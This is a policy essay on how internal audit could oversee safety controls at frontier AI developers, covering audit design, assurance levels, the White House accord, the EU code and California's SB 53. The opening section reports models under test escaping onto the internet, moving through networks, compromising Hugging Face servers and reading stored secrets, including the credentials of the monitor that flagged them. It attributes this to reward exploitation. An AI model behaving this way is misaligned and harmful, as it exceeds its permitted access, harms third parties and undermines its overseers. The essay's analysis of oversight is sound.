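OpenAI's own technical report describes further signals. In late May, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), one of the company's teams saw that models under test had used a flaw to get onto the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. At Hugging Face the agents went on to run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

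This fits Schuett's argument in one respect. An internal audit team with access to the emails could have told the board that employees doubted the monitoring, that executives had replied by citing a release date, and that models had since escaped. It could also have asked who had the authority to stop an evaluation and what evidence would require them to do so. These questions concern a control, and answering them doesn't take much knowledge of machine learning.

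An auditor could also have recorded why the staff on call let the evaluation continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether the staff misread the alert, lacked the authority to act or felt pressure to finish.

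Timing would have been a problem, because only weeks passed between the first escape that the team noticed and the attack on Hugging Face. Schuett suggests two to four weeks for a typical audit, so a report for a quarterly board meeting could easily have arrived too late. The chief audit executive would have had to telephone the chair of the audit committee, much as Cynthia Cooper went directly to the chair at WorldCom. The emails came earlier and would have left more time if somebody had passed them to the chief audit executive.

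Internal auditors could not have made the decision on June 27, because they don't run evaluations and can't halt them. They probably wouldn't have found the underlying cause either. Constantin reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company initially understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers didn't intend) to solve hard tasks. If the company's own researchers took time to see this, a small audit team probably wouldn't have seen it first.

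Another report poses more of a problem for Schuett's argument, because it suggests that the board already had some of the information. Five people cited in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, said employees had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some of those employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The warnings concerned matters such as how many employees could see sensitive code, so they don't show that directors knew about the poor monitoring of tests. An employee's complaint is also easier to ignore than an audit finding with evidence and a deadline. But if the directors heard the warnings, understood them and agreed with management's priorities, better information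 would not have changed what they did.

Internal audit's role as a whistleblower contact looks more useful after October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The three had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, and they dispute its account. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say to a manager. An internal auditor could offer them a confidential route to the board, but couldn't promise that they would keep their jobs unless the board was prepared to protect them.

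OpenAI denies that it ignores warnings. The most detailed version of its answer to the Times is in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese retelling of the Times story. A spokesperson said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster. It had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening the safeguards around research and testing. At the end of September it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Executives can therefore act on internal warnings without an auditor, at least after a public disaster. Another spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. A Reuters source said a senior executive had moved a quarter of the production engineers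 to security work in August.

The company has also begun to publish incidents in which its models misbehave. It disclosed six new ones in September under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). As with management's yearly assessment of financial controls, the company is reporting on itself, and readers can't tell from the disclosures whether it left any incidents out.

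An internal auditor could check both the list and the claim about internal channels with ordinary methods. She could search the monitoring logs for incidents missing from the list. She could also take 25 warnings that employees sent in the past year and find out who read each one, what they decided and how long it took.

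## How an internal audit function at an AI developer would work

Schuett's proposal leaves many practical choices open. Gomez and colleagues examine four of them: what an internal audit team at a frontier AI developer should cover, who should do the work, how often audits should happen and what the auditors need to see. They reason from auditing standards and practice in other industries. They didn't test the options at a developer, so their ratings of cost and disruption are informed guesses.

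### What the team would cover

The possible audits fall into three levels, depending on whether the auditor examines a model, the technical systems around it or the people who decide what happens to it:

| Level | Example of a question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for hacking ability reflect what the model can really do? | Fast | High | High |
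| System | Would monitoring catch someone copying the model? | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can overrule a decision to delay a release? | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model-level audits examine the danger most directly, but their results go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. A system-level audit can show that monitoring works in the company's live operations, but not how dangerous the underlying model is. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longest, but a company's decision-making can look sound in its documents while its technical controls fail. The credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet attackers exploited known software flaws that it had not repaired. Covering all three levels costs the most, but it gives auditors a chance to notice at one level what they missed at another.

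The chief audit executive decides where to start by working backwards from a possible disaster. If the disaster is a major cyberattack carried out with the company's model, she traces the steps that lead to it and marks the points where the company could stop it. She can audit each of these points, which include the tests of the model's hacking ability, the decision to release it, the filters on its answers, the monitoring of its use and the response once somebody notices an attack.

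In a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, an audit of the hacking tests takes 100 days, one of the filters another 100 and one of incident response 80. Schuett suggests starting with a team of three. If the plan counts days of one auditor's time and a full-time auditor works 220 days a year, the three audits would take about 42 percent of the team's year. A team of that size couldn't cover every serious risk at all three levels each year.

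### Auditing a process and evaluating a model

An evaluator who tests a model's hacking ability sets it tasks and reports which ones it can do. An auditor asks whether the company ran the tests it had promised, on the right version, before the release, and whether somebody with authority acted on the results. A company may follow its procedure perfectly and still learn little because the test is far too easy, or it may skip testing altogether and release a model that happens to be harmless.

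Some reviews fall in between. For example, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for checking whether someone could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous capability levels. METR made recommendations about the method but did not test the model itself.

The model-level audits that Gomez and colleagues describe go further, because an auditor can't tell whether a test reflects a model's real abilities unless someone runs a different test and compares the results. Internal audit can occasionally hire a specialist to do this. But if it regularly ran its own evaluations and the company used them to approve releases, it would become part of the process it audits, much like a bank's model validation team.

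### Who does the work and to whom they report

An in-house team knows the company, can spend months checking that problems are fixed, and keeps sensitive material inside, but outsiders may see its work as the company assessing itself. An outside provider can start quickly with established methods and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works, and the company has to share secrets with it. It may also want to sell the company other services. A company can switch arrangements later. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function to a mixed one and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

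Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement, which auditors call co-sourcing. The company employs a permanent chief audit executive, who is responsible for the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues think this best balances independence, expertise and security, though it requires more coordination.

An outside specialist may still not see the evidence. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses about its detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence behind them. If a specialist contributes to an internal audit in this way, the board should know which conclusions depend on evidence that only the company's employees have seen.

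Governance audits need people who can interview staff and read documents critically, and system audits need people with ordinary IT audit experience. Only model-level audits need scarce AI safety specialists, so these audits are the obvious ones to share with outsiders. A developer could also recruit auditors from its own safety team, but they would need a waiting period before auditing controls they had helped design.

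The chief audit executive reports to the board, as at other companies. Gomez and colleagues also want auditors to be separate from the product and safety teams and shielded from incentives tied to developing or deploying models. At a company that pays its staff in shares, this would probably mean paying auditors entirely in cash, which might make it harder to hire specialists, who are scarce.

### How often they audit and what they can see

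Revising the audit plan takes far fewer resources than carrying out audits, because it mostly uses the chief audit executive's own time. Gomez and colleagues recommend that a frontier developer, at a minimum, write a yearly plan and update it regularly, for example every quarter. A plan written in the summer of 2025 would have needed changing before the end of the year. In August, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people using its model closely directed the operations, but in November it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

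For the audits themselves, they suggest a different pace for each kind of control:

- Yearly audits suit governance and the more stable systems.
- Audits every three or six months suit the riskiest areas, especially after an incident, but they take safety staff away from other work.
- Unscheduled reviews of six to eight weeks can deal with a new problem that isn't in the plan.
- Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time, and is best for systems that produce good records.

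Continuous auditing adds a control that someone else must check. If the software stops receiving records from one group of servers, auditors may take the lack of alerts to mean that those servers have no problems.

Gomez and colleagues describe auditors' access using four categories of information from *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern safety. Procedural information describes how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff actually do. Technical information includes test results, system logs and the model itself.

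An auditor without operational information can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works, and one without technical information can say almost nothing about the model. Gomez and colleagues therefore want auditors to say openly that they can give only limited assurance when they lack the necessary access.

The internal audit profession's rule of unrestricted access is risky at a company whose models would be dangerous if stolen. The proposed compromise is to give each auditor only the access her task requires. Generalists would read policies on the company's normal systems. Technical specialists would examine models and security records in a closed environment that has no outside network connection, prevents copying and logs everything they do. OpenAI has already given outside evaluators at Apollo Research temporary access to the hidden reasoning of two models, with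 a cap on the volume of queries. At most companies, the security team would decide who may see what. When that team is under audit, the board would have to settle any dispute over access.

### An invented audit of two promises

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to finish its dangerous-capability tests before each release, and to apply stronger security if a model crosses a threshold in those tests. In July, the chief audit executive starts auditing whether the developer kept both promises during the 12 months to June 30.

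Neither promise is precise enough to test. "Release" could mean only a public launch, and the framework doesn't list the stronger security measures or set a date for them. Homewood and colleagues describe two main ways to deal with this. A reviewer can grade the company against the framework's wording, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. Or the company can translate each promise into specific controls, and the reviewer checks whether they exist and work.

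Here management chooses specific controls and agrees three definitions with the auditor in writing:

- A release is any event that gives people or AI agents outside the development team access to a new version of a model.
- The tests are finished when the testing team has recorded a result for every required test on that version.
- If a model crosses the threshold, a listed set of security measures must be working before the release.

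If management insists that only public launches count, the auditor should tell the board, because a model can do serious harm before any customer uses it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in internal testing.

The company's release register lists 18 releases, 12 public and six internal. The auditor starts from server logs and access permissions, which show every version that anyone could use, and counts 23. The five missing from the register are all internal. If she had started from the register, she could have found faults only in releases that somebody had remembered to enter. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this danger "portfolio blindness", which means checking a company's most visible system and missing a riskier one elsewhere.

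There are only 23 releases, so she checks them all. She takes the time of the last test from the testing system's own log, since the date on a signed report could be wrong, and compares it with the time the first outside user got access. She also compares a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the released one, because a company can test one version and release another. For two models, an outside specialist repeats a hacking test in the closed environment, and the results match those in the files.

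Twenty-two releases are in order, but one is not: an internal coding model that employees began using on March 3. Its hacking tests finished on March 12 and put it over the threshold, but the stronger security was not working until March 27. Employees had therefore used the model for nine days before its hacking tests were finished, and the model had gone 24 days without the security it needed.

The company's launch software blocks a release until someone attaches the test results, but internal tools can also go live through the infrastructure team, which doesn't use that software. All five missing releases took this route. The company kept the promise for the other four only because the testers happened to finish in time. This is a deficiency in design, not carelessness by the engineer who switched the model on, so reminding engineers of the rules wouldn't fix it.

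Management proposes a rating of "medium" because 22 of 23 releases complied and nothing bad happened. The chief audit executive chooses "high" because the model was over the threshold, any later internal release could take the same route, and nothing else in the company would have stopped it. She gives more weight to what could have happened than to what did, as auditors do with a material weakness in financial reporting. But there is no agreed scale for AI risks, and another sensible auditor might have sided with management. She keeps her rating and tells the board about the disagreement.

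Her report to the board could fit on a page:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The release control worked for all 12 public releases. For internal releases, its design is inadequate. |
| Finding | Five internal releases bypassed the launch software. One model was in use for nine days before its tests were finished, and for 24 days without the required security. |
| Possible consequence | Staff, AI agents or an intruder could misuse a dangerous model before the company knows what it can do. |
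| Recommendation | Make every route to release depend on finished tests. |
| Management's response | Agrees to the repair by September 30. Disputes the "high" rating. |
| Person responsible | Head of infrastructure |
| Not covered | Whether the tests are hard enough and whether the threshold is in the right place |

The last row reflects Homewood and colleagues' distinction between compliance and adequacy. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk.

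The board then has to decide whether to delay anything. Homewood and colleagues set out three options: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Delaying nothing gives the company little reason to hurry, and waiting for full compliance could block a release because of a missing signature. In this case the board could reasonably suspend new internal releases through the infrastructure team until the repair is finished.

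The auditor can retest in October without waiting for a real release. He or she can ask an engineer to try to deploy a harmless dummy model without test results, and see whether the software blocks the attempt.

### Where the comparison with financial audit breaks down

The invented audit looks much like an audit of supplier payments, but it went smoothly partly because management agreed to clear definitions. Real frameworks are often vaguer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds and that no standardised external audits exist. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause in Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Because the clause only permits consultation, the company cannot breach it. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace such clauses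 with requirements to consult an expert when a particular result occurs. An auditor could check compliance with those requirements, but precise promises also make it easier for others to catch a company breaking them.

AI developers also produce few events to test, and the events differ from one another. An auditor who checks all 23 of a year's releases has no sampling risk about that year, but she still knows little about the next year. If each release had a 10 percent chance of going wrong, all 23 would still go well about 9 percent of the time (0.9^23). This calculation also assumes that releases are alike, as supplier payments roughly are from day to day. A small chatbot update and the first model able to run a cyberattack by itself each count as one release, so a 96 percent compliance rate means little if the exception was the dangerous release.

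Internal auditors may come to examine training runs as well as releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI also expects its guidelines to change as it learns more, so the criteria would differ from one audit to the next.

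An AI developer's controls can change every month, while a payment approval usually works the same way all year. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because the company adds a tool, loosens a filter or sends requests to a different model. An eight-week internal review could describe a control that has already changed twice. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes the same problem for outside auditors, whose methods are developing more slowly than the systems they evaluate.

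Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of each check to what it covers. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to count. Accountants can ask whether an error would matter to an investor, but there is no comparable test for a change such as a slightly looser filter.

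Rare catastrophes are the hardest problem. Auditors can check payments by sampling them because errors are common enough to turn up in a sample. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1 percent chance. The first has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and the second about a 99 percent chance. Ten years without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of which developer is safer, even though the first is ten times as likely to have one in any given year.

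Auditors have to look for other evidence, such as near misses, and deliberately attack the controls instead of waiting for them to fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. An internal audit team could commission the same exercise every few months to learn where the monitoring fails, but it still couldn't reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

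### When outside evaluators could rely on internal audit

Outside evaluators may soon have to decide how much internal work to trust. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The team isn't necessarily internal audit, because it may be part of the management that internal audit would have to examine.

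Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. This rules it out as a substitute for an outside audit, but an outsider could still use its work as evidence. How much it could use depends on the confidence the outsider wants to give. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What the outsider works with | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
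|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Access to one system, an overview of its safeguards, and the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, internal safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas it didn't sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
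| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

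They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels weren't yet feasible.

At AAL-1, the outside assessor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. An internal auditor's tested finding would be better evidence than a manager's signature, so using it could only improve the result. At AAL-2, the assessor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It could use internal audit's files to decide where to look and to run fewer routine tests, provided it repeated some of the tests internal audit had done.

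At AAL-3, auditors aim to detect most concealment, and the company's own employees can't settle whether the company is hiding something. AAL-4 requires separate teams that share no dependencies, so outside auditors could rely on almost none of internal audit's work. Internal audit would therefore save them the most work at the lower levels, which give the public the least assurance.

Within AAL-1 and AAL-2, outside auditors could follow the accounting firms' rules for relying on internal audit. Internal audit would have to be competent and objective, and the outside auditors would rely on it mainly for controls that take little judgement to check, such as whether the company removes people's access to its models when they leave. The work would also have to be recent. If the company changed a control in May, a successful test from April would not show that the current control works.

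Homewood and colleagues see internal and outside reviews as complements, partly because a company that reviews itself first can fix problems before the more expensive outsiders arrive. But the cheapest outside review they describe could rely far too much on the company's own documents. In this "minimalist" version, a Big Four accounting firm uses only structural information, which includes earlier internal reviews. In the invented example, such a firm would probably have passed the company if internal audit had started from the release register, because the five missing releases wouldn't have appeared in the documents. The more ambitious versions add specialists, interviews and eventually technical evidence, which could have revealed the missing releases.

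Outsiders may also come to need internal audit less if developers adopt the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Evaluators would work continuously inside a developer with access like an employee's, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and take serious unresolved concerns to the board.

So far these visits have been short. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. They estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' computing environments had restarted or shut down early. An internal audit team could have checked before the incident whether the company's records were complete, and it could check the company's fixes after the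 visitors leave.

However good internal audit is, outsiders should do some checks themselves:

- They should build their own list of models and releases from the company's systems, including models that only employees use. Every other test depends on this list.
- They should confirm that the company released the same version it had tested.
- They should run their own tests for the most dangerous capabilities, and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold.
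- They should repeat some of the internal auditors' tests and examine some items that the internal auditors didn't choose.
- They should talk privately to the chief audit executive and to other employees, and compare draft audit reports with the final ones.
- They should judge for themselves how serious each fault is and whether the framework is strict enough.

Most of these checks are quick. An outsider could compare the dates of all 23 releases in a few days, though the capability tests would take much longer. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the outsider to count the refusal against it, as a financial auditor would.

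## What AI developers have committed to and what the law asks

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. The six companies promised the White House that they would check the controls on their AI models much as listed companies check their accounts. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the title Duball uses in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

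### The accord's four layers

The text fills about a page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
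- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the people who run the controls and both kinds of auditor, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

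Each layer has a rough counterpart in the rules for company accounts:

| The accord | Nearest counterpart for accounts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Controls over models | Financial controls, which management must assess under Section 404(a) | Executives don't have to certify the controls or publish a conclusion about them |
| Internal team | None in Sarbanes-Oxley, though the NYSE requires internal audit | The accord includes the team from the start |
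| External auditor or evaluator | Attestation by a registered accounting firm under Section 404(b) | No registration, common standard or public opinion |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee under Section 301 | No reported power to appoint or pay the external auditor |

The accord goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley by including an internal team, but the team only checks that controls operate as intended, which the PCAOB would call a test of operation. A filter that has to block any request containing a phrase from a list could do this perfectly and still let most dangerous requests through because the list is too short. The team would have nothing to report unless the company also asked it to judge the filter's design. The external auditor has to assess whether the controls are "working", which the companies might reasonably read as either including or excluding their design.

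The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also leaves the companies room for interpretation. An evaluator who tests one model's hacking ability learns about that model, but not whether the company would have stopped its release. The accord calls for an assessment of the controls, so a model test alone shouldn't count, though a company in a hurry may treat it as enough.

### What the accord leaves open

The internal team reports to the board committee, as it should. But the accord apparently doesn't settle who appoints the team's leader, sets her pay or can dismiss her. If the head of research has all three powers, presenting to directors every quarter won't make her independent of him.

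It is also unclear what makes a board committee independent. US law bars audit committee members at listed companies from taking consulting fees from the company or being affiliated with it. That definition wouldn't solve the problem at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg, who signed the accord for the company, controls most of the votes and can replace any director who presses him too hard.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan gives the full list from a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.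 The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The December statement describes the internal team's job as monitoring model safety. In September, the people who run the controls were responsible for monitoring, and the internal team was supposed to check their work. That distinction separates internal audit from management. A company could now meet the deadline by renaming its existing safety team, leaving nobody inside to check that team's work. The White House may not have intended any change, since a one-line summary can easily lose the distinction.

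The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies are due to hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards have to exist. An auditor hired that early may end up helping to write the standards and then judging the company against them. The board committees may also hold their first compliance meetings when few requirements are in place.

Large listed companies had more time to prepare. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in July 2002, and the first Section 404 reports covered fiscal years ending in or after mid-November 2004. Companies could also use the framework COSO had published in 1992. The AI companies gave themselves 28 days to hire an auditor, and each is to write its own minimum standards. They have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, but until they do, "effective" could mean something different at each of the six companies.

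Neither the accord nor the December list includes a promise to publish the auditors' findings. The public may therefore learn that a company has an auditor but not whether the auditor was satisfied. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a listed company subject to attestation must publish the accounting firm's opinion even if it is adverse.

The accord also carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Under Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive who willfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. An AI executive who falsely told the White House that an internal team existed might face legal trouble under other laws, but not under the accord.

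### Supporters, critics and the task force

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

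Outside the government and the companies, the reaction was more cautious. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the pact names no auditors and isn't legally binding.

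A reasonable argument for starting with promises is that nobody has an agreed method for auditing a frontier developer, so a law written now could lock in the wrong one. Even with decades of auditing experience to draw on, the PCAOB had to replace its first standard on financial controls after three years. If six companies each try a different approach in 2027, lawmakers may learn which works. But the companies would have to publish enough for outsiders to compare the results, and the accord doesn't commit them to do that.

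In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells AI assurance services, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the problem a giant loophole. Her company could benefit from stricter rules about who qualifies, but the question is a good one. Before 2002, US accounting firms mostly dealt with the same problem by reviewing one another. After Enron and WorldCom, Congress decided that this wasn't enough and created the PCAOB to inspect them. No equivalent body inspects AI auditors, so a developer can choose one that has never done this kind of work or that hopes to sell it something else.

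Some supervision comes from the task force that Trump announced the week after the companies' meeting (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told the companies to report incidents in which their models go wrong (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, knows the Sarbanes-Oxley arrangement well. He ran the SEC in 2020, when it widened the exemption from attestation for smaller companies.

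The dates that the task force obtained in December make it easier to check whether a company has kept its commitments. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding, so a company that misses a date would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. That displeasure may matter a lot to companies that sell to the government, but it is unpredictable because it depends on who is in office and what else they want from the company.

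### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, mentions internal audit by name. Its Safety and Security chapter is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", a legal category that covers the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs the chapter agrees to divide four responsibilities among its staff and directors: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and providing assurance. This division closely follows the three lines model, with the board above the lines.

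Under the code, assurance means providing "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" to the board or another suitable independent body that the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. It therefore covers the design of those processes as well as their operation. The code is broader in this respect than the accord's description of the internal team.

The code is less firm about who has to provide the assurance. Its list of people who may receive responsibilities includes "if available, internal assurance providers (e.g. an internal audit function)". A company therefore doesn't break the code simply by lacking an internal audit function.

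But the code also describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient, which makes internal audit harder to avoid. In this arrangement, the company assigns assurance to a suitable person or group, such as a chief audit executive or a board subcommittee. That person or group should be "supported by an internal audit function, or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate". A company can choose another arrangement, but then it loses the presumption that it has done enough. A compliance team that wrote the safety procedures isn't equivalent to an internal audit function, because it would be reviewing its own work, but a company might argue that it is.

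The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Following the code is one way to show that they do. The Act itself doesn't require internal audit. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the Commission in another way that it complies with the Act.

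### California's SB 53 and bills elsewhere

California's law is binding but much less specific. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to a list of subjects, from testing for catastrophic risk to protecting unreleased models from theft. One item on the list reads, in full: "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes."

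SB 53 doesn't require internal audit. A developer could meet the law's internal governance requirement by describing a safety committee that the head of research chairs, or a compliance team that reports to the chief executive. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but the law doesn't require a yearly audit.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company complies. A signatory of the White House accord could therefore turn its promise into a legal duty by writing the internal team into its California framework. For example, the attorney general could enforce a commitment that "the chief audit executive tests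 our release controls every year and reports to the board." Because such a commitment is enforceable, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

For a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum penalty of 3 percent would be $600 million, while one violation in California could cost at most $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough outside audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that cared only about the California fine might not buy the audit.

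SB 53 also gives employees part of what Schuett wanted from internal audit by requiring large developers to have a channel through which employees who work on catastrophic risks can report dangers anonymously. The developer must update the employee monthly on its response, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Unlike Schuett's internal auditors, the people who run the channel don't have to be independent of management.

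*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law could affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. For internal audit, one choice is how much detail the state expects in the sentence or two a company writes about its internal governance. If California accepts a vague description, companies will probably use it everywhere.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to Section 404(b). It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, whose report would have assessed their internal controls. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have affected internal audit only indirectly, by encouraging developers to test their controls before the outside auditor arrived, as Section 404(b) does for listed companies.

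Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. The tests could reveal that a model is dangerous, but not that employees had been using it for nine days before anybody tested it, which is the kind of fault internal audit looks for. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

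The accord leaves open whether its measures will become laws or regulations. A law that copied the four layers word for word would have the same gaps, so Congress would still have to decide who can fire the head of the internal team and who can read the external auditor's conclusion.

### What the companies' own documents promise

Companies describe many kinds of internal review in their safety frameworks, but very little of it is internal audit. The frameworks they published in 2025 show the difference:

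| Company and document | Who checks inside the company | What kind of check this is |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Executives review the results, and the framework also falls under the company's independent internal audit and board oversight | Includes internal audit |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, and the company reviews its own compliance between outside reviews | Compliance review by unnamed reviewers |
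| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A Safety Advisory Group advises management, and a board committee oversees its decisions | Safety committee |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Internal councils review and approve the response when a model nears a dangerous capability | Safety committee |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Senior leaders decide on releases after a risk assessment | Management review |
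| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Designated employees own particular risks | Ownership of risks |

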